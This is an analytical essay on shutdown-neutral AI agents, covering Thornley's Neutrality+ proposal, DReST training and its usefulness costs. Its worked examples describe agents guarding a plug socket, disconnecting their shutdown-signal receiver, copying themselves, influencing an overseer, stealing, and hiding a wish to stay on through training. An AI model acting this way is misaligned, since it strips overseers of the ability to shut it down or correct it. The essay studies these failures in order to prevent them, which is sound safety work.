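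Thornley argues that a robot that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown can still try to avoid other dangers, such as being hit by cars. Developers can define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, which a car doesn't send. A robot destroyed by a car then has a run of the same length as one that keeps working until the signal comes, so being neutral about length doesn't stop it from preferring to keep working. If the signal never comes, that counts as one of the possible lengths.

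In his example, a robot that collects rubbish is about to cross a road. The shutdown signal will arrive at the fifth timestep whatever the robot does, and the robot gains 1 unit of utility for each timestep it works before then.

- **Cross now:** a 50% chance of working for all four timesteps and a 50% chance that a car disables it immediately. The expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.
- **Wait:** no work at the first timestep, then three timesteps of work. The expected utility is 3.

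Both options have the same length, so a neutral robot compares their expected utilities in the ordinary way and waits. It would cross only if its chance of getting across safely were above 75%.

So a neutral agent still values staying in working order as a means to its goals, and its users will usually want it to. But this creates a problem if people turn the agent off without sending the signal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technician will unplug the robot, and the robot can prevent this by guarding the socket for one timestep. The numbers are the same as at the road, so the robot guards the socket.

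If pulling the plug sends the shutdown signal first, the robot does not guard the socket, because doing so would gain nothing in a short run and lose a timestep of work in a long one. Developers therefore need to make sure every ordinary way of turning the agent off also sends the signal.

### Could caution about damage spread to shutdown?

The definition separates damage from shutdown, but a neural network may not learn to separate them. A robot will wait at the road whether it wants to avoid damage or wants to avoid anything that would stop it, including shutdown. It earns the same reward either way, so this task can't teach the network the difference.

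*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* gives an example of this kind of mistake. Agents were trained to reach a coin in a game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, they ignored it and went to the end of the level. Their behavior in training had fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end, and they had learned the
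 second instead of the first.

DReST gives the agent some practice at treating the shutdown signal differently from damage. Developers could strengthen this by putting both in the same task, so that the agent learns to avoid the cars while choosing at random when the signal will arrive. Otherwise, the agent might learn caution in one setting and neutrality in another, and apply the wrong one in an unfamiliar case.

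Some cases are ambiguous even to people. An unknown command that ends one of the agent's processes could be an attack or an operator turning the agent off. An agent trained to defend a server against intruders would get a lot of practice at blocking such commands.

### A bonus that cancels

Suppose an agent values running for its own sake, so its utility includes a bonus for longer runs. If the agent satisfies Neutrality+, it follows directly from the definition that this bonus has no effect on its choices.

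An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ adds up an option's expected utility at each possible length. Let v be the utility of what happens during the run, and let b(l) be a bonus that depends only on the run's length, l. When the agent compares options X and Y, the difference between their totals is

Σ [v(X at l) + b(l)] − Σ [v(Y at l) + b(l)] = Σ v(X at l) − Σ v(Y at l)

The same lengths are possible under both options, so each bonus appears once on each side and cancels, however large it is.

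The paperclip maker from the original example shows both this and which kinds of value don't cancel. Each sum in the table is the agent's utility in a one-step run plus its utility in a two-step run.

| What the agent values | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 1 + 3 = **4** | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Paperclips, plus 1,000 for a two-step run | 1 + 1,003 = **1,004** | 0 + 1,002 = 1,002 |
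| Paperclips, plus 2 for the act of resisting | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 4 = **6** |

The bonus of 1,000 leaves the difference between the options at 2, so the agent still allows shutdown. An agent that maximized expected utility would resist, because it would get about 902 on average by resisting and about 101 by allowing shutdown.

More fundamentally, the bonus makes no difference because an agent's choices among runs of one length determine its utilities for those runs only up to an added constant, and the bonus adds the same constant to each of them. An agent with the bonus therefore has the same preferences, in the behavioural sense, as one without it.

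The agent could also favor long runs by giving more weight to everything it achieves in them, and this effect doesn't cancel. Suppose utility in a two-step run counts m times as much as in a one-step run. In the table's top row, allowing shutdown is then worth 1 + 3m and resisting is worth 2m, so the agent still allows shutdown. But if surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful, resisting could be worth 10m, and the agent would resist whenever m was above one-seventh. Developers who set the relative weights of different run lengths would need to check that later training hadn't changed them.

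The derivation also assumes that the agent already satisfies Neutrality+. If an agent has only learned to choose at random in certain tasks and maximizes expected utility elsewhere, its bonus for long runs counts fully toward the expected utility it maximizes.

### Kinds of survival that still count

In the table's bottom row, the agent values the act of resisting, so resisting gains it 2 at each length. Thornley has to exclude only this kind of preference.

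Even a weak preference for resisting shutdown could be dangerous. If resisting takes as much effort as making one paperclip, an agent that values resisting slightly more than one paperclip will resist.

An agent might also value the existence of copies of itself. A copy made at the first timestep exists whether the original's run is short or long, so its value doesn't cancel either. If having a copy is worth two paperclips to the agent and making one uses up one paperclip, the agent makes the copy. It would do so even if the copy did no work, so this motive is different from wanting a helper to make more paperclips. A shutdown signal shared by all copies wouldn't remove the motive, but it would let people stop them all at once.

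A further problem is that the length of a run counts only the time until the signal arrives, so continuing to operate afterwards doesn't make the run longer. Suppose the paperclip maker can disconnect its signal receiver from its power supply, which takes one paperclip's worth of effort but lets it make five more paperclips after the signal. Its total rises from 1 to 5 if the signal comes early and from 3 to 7 if it comes late, so Neutrality requires it to disconnect the receiver.

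This agent cares only about paperclips made after the signal, not about survival for its own sake. Thornley's examples avoid the problem because they count only what happens before shutdown, and his assumption that resisting leaves the agent worse off rules out cases like this one. In a real system, developers would need either a signal that cuts the power in a way the agent can't tamper with, or an agent that doesn't care what happens after the signal.

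### Which run lengths training rewards

Whether an agent comes to value survival depends partly on what its training rewards. The plain coin reward trains the coin robot to press the delay button. Over many tasks, similar rewards could produce a general habit of staying on.

DReST largely removes this pressure, because a perfectly played run of either length earns the same reward before the repetition discount. Imperfect runs can still earn different amounts. For example, an agent might collect 90% of the available value in short runs but only 50% in long ones, because long runs are harder. With the usual λ of 0.9, a long run would then earn more than a short one only after the agent had chosen the short length at least six more times than the long one. Until the agent gets better at long runs, DReST pushes it somewhat towards short ones.

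Ordinary training can also push agents towards shorter runs. Gunter and colleagues describe the extreme case, an agent that gets a negative reward until it shuts down and so shuts down as soon as it can. A more common cause is *discounting*, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, measured this effect in language models that complete tasks across several apps. Their method gives a model credit for each turn according to the progress that follows and whether the task succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.95, an idle turn reduces the credit for earlier turns by 5% of the value of the rewards still to come. They call this a "length tax."

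In groups of attempts at the same task where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit 92–94% of the time with discounting. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts without discounting reduced this to 5–16%.

With discounting, the trained models took fewer turns than models trained with a standard method that rewards only the final outcome. Runs were 9% shorter for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter for the 9-billion-parameter model. Without discounting, run lengths stayed close to those of the standard method. The table shows how discounting affected the 9-billion-parameter model.

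| Tasks | Turns without discounting | Turns with discounting | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

So a common training setting can change how long agents run even when nobody is trying to influence how they respond to shutdown. But these runs end when the model declares that it has finished or reaches a turn limit, not when a shutdown signal arrives. A model that finishes quickly may still have a reason to avoid being stopped early. If it would succeed on turn 20, the reward for success is worth about 0.38 at the start, and it gets none of that reward if someone shuts it down on turn 10.

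Developers also have a reason not to discount, since removing the discount raised the task completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points at the three model sizes. Training without a discount could make agents more likely to resist shutdown. According to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the less an agent's goal discounts the future, the larger the share of possible goals that lead it to avoid shutdown. But that result is about the discount in the goal the agent learns, which may differ from the one used in training.

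DReST lets developers discount later rewards without favouring short runs, because it divides the agent's discounted result by the best discounted result possible at the chosen length.

### Before, after or alongside ordinary training

Companies train language models in several stages, and ordinary training after DReST could make a model less neutral. In the October experiments on language models, training with an ordinary reward made Qwen3-14B more willing to give something up to be shut down later. It might well do the same to a model that had already learned to be neutral.

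Developers could try to prevent this by penalizing the model for moving away from its neutral choices during later training. Cullen and colleagues mention a similar penalty as a possible alternative to DReST, where the model is penalized for departing from a policy that chooses at random. Agent training doesn't always include such penalties. Ma and colleagues, for example, don't penalize their models for moving away from an earlier version.

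Training with DReST last would avoid this erosion, but by then the model might value staying on and understand its training well enough to hide this. Biyani and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour persisted through safety training. Using DReST throughout training would reduce both risks, but most of the agent's tasks might still use an ordinary reward.

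A simple calculation shows how much the share of DReST tasks could matter. Suppose an agent plays the grid with coins worth 2 and 4 in series of 32 runs, with λ at 0.9. Some series use DReST, while the others pay the value of the coin divided by 4. If the agent can't tell which reward applies, its best policy depends on the share of series that use DReST:

| Share of series that use DReST | How often the best policy chooses the long run |
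|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | About 65% |
| 20% | About 93% |
| Below about 16% | Always |

Cullen and colleagues think even the agent that chooses the long run 93% of the time is random enough for the argument for neutrality to apply. So DReST wouldn't have to cover most of the training, at least in this grid.

The calculation holds only if the agent can't tell the two kinds of series apart. If it can, its best policy is to choose at random when DReST applies and always choose the long run when it doesn't, whatever the share of each kind. Real DReST tasks might be easy to recognize, because they need predictable outcomes and clear ways to change the length of the run. Developers could make them harder to recognize by giving ordinary tasks the same features.

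### From random choices to motives

Researchers can test only some of an agent's choices, but they need to know what it will do in other situations. An agent that chooses at random in these tests might be neutral, might have learned a narrow rule about questions that mention run lengths, or might be hiding a wish to stay on.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* gives a reason for concern. If an agent in a new situation can reach n states that it could keep revisiting, and its goal gives enough weight to the future, then at least n out of every n + 1 goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of the goals.

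The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it, and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Thornley would reject the second assumption, because he expects training to favour simple lessons such as POST. The theorem shows why an agent's random choices in familiar tasks are limited evidence of how it will choose in unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show that most agents trained with DReST would resist shutdown.

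Cullen and colleagues' main experiments don't settle these questions. They fine-tune each model with either DReST or an ordinary reward, so they don't test what happens when one follows the other or when developers mix the two. They also measure the models' choices but don't look for a motive behind those choices.

A more direct test would start with several copies of one model. Researchers would train some copies with DReST and then on tasks that reward persistence, some in the reverse order, and some on different mixtures of the two. A control group would train only on the tasks that reward persistence. Researchers would then test all the copies in situations designed to distinguish between the possible motives.

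| Choice | A neutral agent that cares only about its task | An agent that values persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the signal at a small loss to the task | Declines | Accepts if it values the extra time enough |
| Delay the signal at no loss | Chooses at random | Accepts |
| Avoid damage at a small loss, for a larger expected gain on the task | Accepts | Accepts |
| Keep an idle copy running at a small loss | Declines | Accepts if it values copies enough |
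| Stay on after the signal at a small loss, with no benefit to the task | Declines | Accepts if it values staying on enough |

The choice with no loss would be especially useful, because even a weak preference for resisting shutdown should show up when resisting has no downside. The choice about damage would show whether a copy had stayed neutral or had stopped protecting itself.

An agent that was hiding its motive could still pass these tests. To check, researchers could apply DReST to two groups of copies, the first of which had already learned to value persistence and the second of which had trained only on neutral tasks. They would then give both groups a small amount of training that rewards persistence. If the first group started resisting shutdown much sooner than the second, DReST had probably suppressed the motive without removing it.

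## What neutrality costs in usefulness

Developers are unlikely to use neutral agents unless the agents still do their jobs well. Thorstad argues that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He accepts that some safety measures, such as those that protect privacy, justify such a loss. But he objects that developers would give up performance before anyone has shown that agents are likely to resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake.

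### A button worth any number of coins

Thorstad's example uses a grid like the coin robot's. A run lasts two timesteps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent often learns to press it, because the extra time lets it collect both coins on the grid. An agent trained with DReST chooses at random between the short run and the long one.

Suppose the short run yields 1 coin and the long run yields N. An ordinary agent collects N coins every time, while a neutral agent averages (1 + N)/2.

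| Coins in the long run | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent (average) | Loss | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 499.5 | 49.95% |

Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent keeps choosing at random however many coins the longer run offers. With only two possible run lengths, though, the loss can approach but never reach half of what the ordinary agent collects. If an agent chose evenly among ten lengths and only the longest was worth much, it would lose close to 90%.

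Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's answer to the similar case of the driver and the windshield also applies here: the agent has no preference for the longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its choice is still bad for a user who would rather have 1,000 coins than 1.

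### A score that can't register the loss

The neutral agent in this example gets a perfect USEFULNESS score. It collects the one coin available in a short run and all N coins available in a long one, so its score is ½ × 1/1 + ½ × N/N = 1. N cancels out, so the score is the same for any N.

Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but that measure would favour the preference they want to train away. Thorstad sees this as a compromise on the requirement that agents pursue their goals competently.

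The USEFULNESS score is a reasonable way to check whether an agent has learned to work well within a run of a given length, but it doesn't measure whether neutral agents get as much done as ordinary ones. In the test grids, agents trained with PPO scored 0.742 with DReST and 0.667 with the plain coin reward. Suppose two agents collected those fractions of the available value in the grid with coins worth 2 and 4. If the DReST agent pressed the button half the time, it would average 0.742 × 3, or about 2.2. If the ordinary agent always pressed it, it would average 0.667 × 4, or about 2.7, despite its lower USEFULNESS. With these scores, the ordinary agent would collect more whenever the long run is worth more than about 1.25 times as much as the short one.

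In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues said they planned to train agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and measure how well these agents pursue goals overall, not just for a given run length. That would be a much better test of Thorstad's charge.

### From random choices to refusals

Thornley partly answers the charge by arguing that competent agents outside training choose between same-length lotteries, so they won't pick at random between a short run and a long one. In Thorstad's grid, pressing the button determines the length of the run with certainty, but an agent's actions in the real world would rarely do so.

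But the loss can be even larger when the length of the run is uncertain. Suppose a long run offers 100 coins, and pressing a button raises the chance of a long run from 1% to 99% but takes time the agent could have used to collect one coin.

| | Coins if the run is short | Coins if the run is long | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 100 | 1.99 |
| Press the button | 0 | 99 | 98.01 |

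At each length, leaving the button alone earns one more coin than pressing it, so a neutral agent never presses it. The agent therefore gives up about 98% of the coins it could expect to collect. An agent that chose at random would average 50 coins.

Thornley is right that neutral agents won't behave as they do in Thorstad's grid, but they can still perform badly, as Thorstad argues. The remaining drawback is that a neutral agent won't give anything up to keep a valuable run going. This matters only when the agent can affect how long it runs and doing so takes something away from its work. It doesn't matter, for example, when people decide when to stop the agent regardless of what it does. Thornley's conclusion that these agents can be useful also assumes that people make early shutdown unlikely.

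The same refusal makes the agent safe. In one of Cullen and colleagues' April prompts, the model collects 21 coins if people shut it down early, which has a 90% chance, and 46 if they shut it down late, for an average of 23.5. If the model influences its human overseer, it collects only 8 or 30 coins, but the chance of a late shutdown rises to 75% and the average to 24.5. A neutral model leaves the overseer alone and gives up one expected coin, a loss most people would gladly accept.

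Users would want an agent not to resist an overseer who shuts it down, but they would be less happy if it let a valuable project end because it wouldn't spend a dollar to renew its server. A neutral agent treats the two cases the same way, assuming the server sends the shutdown signal when the lease expires. To treat them differently, it would need to know which ways of staying on its users approve of. Thornley proposed POST partly so that developers wouldn't have to teach agents such distinctions. The loss of usefulness therefore comes from the same simplicity that is supposed to make neutrality easy to train.

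Developers could count the end of the lease as damage instead of shutdown. But then the agent, like the robot that guards its socket, would pay to renew the lease even when people were letting it run out to turn the agent off.

### A theft that ends a profitable run

A neutral agent also doesn't mind provoking people into shutting it down. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, people will very probably shut it down before the second timestep. If it is still running then, it earns another $100 either way.

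| | Total if shut down early | Total if it keeps running | Chance it keeps running | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 99% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 1% | $3 |

The neutral agent steals because stealing is better by a dollar at either length, even though it reduces the expected total from $100 to $3. Changing how much a dollar counts at each length makes no difference, because stealing would still be better at both.

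Thornley calls this a downside of neutrality and gives three replies. One is that any approach will produce some choices that people dislike, unless developers manage to build an agent that does whatever people want. That is true, but it doesn't excuse this choice. An agent with the same goal that maximized the expected bank balance would work, because it would have to keep running long enough to earn the $100. Neither agent's goal includes honesty, but only the neutral agent steals, because the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it.

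His next reply is that the damage is limited because the agent lets people shut it down afterwards. This is persuasive for a theft of $2, which the user can return, but much less so if the agent's first action does serious harm that nobody can undo, since shutting it down can only prevent further harm.

Thornley's last reply is that people can retrain the agent once they have shut it down. If they teach it to care about avoiding illegal actions, so that it values stealing $2 less, stealing is worth 0 to it in a short run and 100 in a long one. Working is worth 1 and 101, so the agent works. Thornley adds that this partly avoids a common worry in AI safety, that developers must get an agent's goals right on the first attempt because a misaligned agent won't allow a second. On his proposal, only neutrality has to work the first time, and developers can then keep retraining the agent until it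 is useful.

This is the strongest of the three replies, and it gives neutrality an advantage over approaches whose failures are permanent. But Thornley also claims that developers can repeat the process until they have removed all the bad effects of this recklessness, which seems too optimistic. The user prefers working mainly because it keeps a profitable run going, and developers can't give a neutral agent that reason. They can only penalize particular actions that tend to end runs early. After they penalize stealing, the agent might still skip a safety check or insult an important client. Thornley makes a similar complaint about training agents not to tamper with the shutdown button, since no simple rule covers all the ways to do it. The difference is that people can usually recover from a neutral agent's mistakes.

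Punishments that don't rely on shutdown could also help. If people took back the stolen $2, stealing would again yield 0 or 100, and the agent would work. This works only if the agent cares about money that people recover after shutting it down.

### Investing just before shutdown

In Work or Steal, the agent's choice affects how long it runs, but Neutrality+ can also lead to poor choices when the agent's choice has no such effect. In the original choice between Exploit and Invest, the agent has a 1% chance of early shutdown, and Neutrality+ leads it to invest, as its user would want. Suppose the chance is 99% instead, whichever option it chooses. Exploit still yields $1 whether the run is short or long, so its expected value is $1. Invest yields nothing in a short run and $3 in a long one, so its expected value is $0.03.

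The agent still invests if a dollar counts equally at both trajectory lengths, because Neutrality+ leaves out the probability of each length and Invest then wins by 3 to 2. Thornley criticizes Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for investing in such cases, but his own agent also invests under this equal weighting.

This mistake does not improve safety. The chance of early shutdown is the same under both options, so an agent could take it into account here without gaining a reason to resist shutdown.

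Thornley proposes changing how much a dollar counts at each run length. If developers train the agent so that a dollar in a short run counts 99 times as much as a dollar in a long one, Exploit scores 99 + 1 = 100 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3. The agent then chooses Exploit, as it should. But if it keeps those weights when the chance of early shutdown is only 1%, it still chooses Exploit and gives up an investment worth $2.97 on average.

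| Chance of early shutdown | Better for the user | Choice with equal weights | Choice with weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Invest | Invest | Exploit |
| 99% | Exploit | Invest | Exploit |

No fixed weights get both cases right, because the weights alone determine the agent's choice, whatever the real odds are.

Developers could let the weights depend on what the agent learns during the run, but this could bring back the problem that neutrality is meant to solve. Suppose the agent normally counts a dollar in a long run 99 times as much as a dollar in a short one, and reverses these weights if its user warns it of a likely shutdown. It invests and scores 99 × 3 = 297 if it gets no warning, but chooses Exploit and scores 100 if it gets one. An agent that could talk its user out of sending the warning would therefore have a reason to do so, even if this cost some money.

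It would be safer for people to set the weights before each run, using a forecast the agent can't influence. An agent deployed for an afternoon could then have different weights from one deployed for a year. Rescaling therefore works well when people can predict roughly how long a job will last, but poorly when the chance of shutdown changes partway through.

### What the training costs

Neutrality could also make agents slower or more expensive to train, because agents trained with DReST repeat each grid 32 times before moving on to another. Cullen and colleagues call this possible slowdown a "training tax".

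The grid experiments showed little sign that training agents to be neutral makes them less useful. On unfamiliar layouts, the DReST agents soon overtook the ordinary agents, which were trained with the plain coin reward. In the grids used for training, the ordinary agents did better only with PPO, reaching a USEFULNESS of 0.947 against 0.886 for the DReST agents. With A2C, the DReST agents were slightly ahead, at 0.921 against 0.911.

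The researchers also tuned the DReST PPO agents more thoroughly than the plain-reward ones, trying 48 combinations of settings rather than 18, partly because DReST has two extra settings to choose. The extra tuning makes DReST more work to use, and it could explain some of the DReST agents' lead on unfamiliar grids.

The results for language models were less favourable. In the April experiment, the DReST model reached a fairly high USEFULNESS almost as quickly as the conventionally trained model but took significantly longer to reach the maximum. Cullen and colleagues don't yet know why. These training runs took 5 to 9 hours on a single graphics card, so even a large slowdown was manageable.

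Running each task many times might add a lot of training time for agents that do real work. Running a one-hour task 32 times takes 32 hours of agent time. Not all of this would be extra, because common methods for training language models already generate several answers to each prompt. The April experiment used batches of four.

Developers also need a wide variety of training tasks. Cullen and colleagues produced their 976 training grids by rotating, mirroring and shifting 34 original layouts. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained with DReST on all 976 had a USEFULNESS of 0.739 in the test grids, compared with 0.510 for agents trained on the 34 originals. Ordinary agents would probably benefit from variety too, but the researchers didn't test this. These methods of producing new grids don't work for tasks like software projects, so developers would have to find or build many more tasks.

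### Which jobs suffer most

Neutrality is least suited to long projects that continue only if the agent keeps other people satisfied. Suppose an agent runs a year-long study, and the funder decides each month whether to shut the agent down. A clear progress report would reassure the funder, but writing it would take a day and wouldn't advance the research. A neutral agent skips the report because it can get more research done that way, however long the study lasts.

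Maintenance work can suffer in the same way, since much of its value comes from the agent staying on duty. For example, an agent might monitor a pumping station and do one unit of useful work per hour. It is supposed to file a status report every hour, which takes 5% of its time. If it doesn't, a safety system almost always shuts it down at the end of the hour. Over a 100-hour shift, an agent that files its reports does about 95 units of work, while one that doesn't usually does about 1. The neutral agent doesn't file them, because for any given shutdown time it gets more monitoring done without them.

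Developers can fix this by making the reports part of the job, so that the agent values filing a report more than the work it misses. This is practical when a job has a few known duties, but harder when staying in operation depends on general good conduct, as it does for an agent that negotiates contracts or deals with customers. A neutral agent will be polite if politeness helps it make a sale, but it won't make an effort just to avoid complaints that could get it shut down.

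Neutrality reduces an agent's usefulness less if people can easily restart it. A coding agent that saves its work can continue in a new run after an unwanted shutdown, so its user might lose only a few minutes. But an agent shut down during a delicate negotiation might not get another chance to reach a deal.

Neutrality should matter least for short tasks, such as answering a question or fixing a single bug, and for longer jobs on a schedule that the agent can't change. If an agent analyses data overnight and its operator always shuts it down at 8 a.m., a neutral agent can't give up a longer run, so it can plan its work just as an ordinary agent would.
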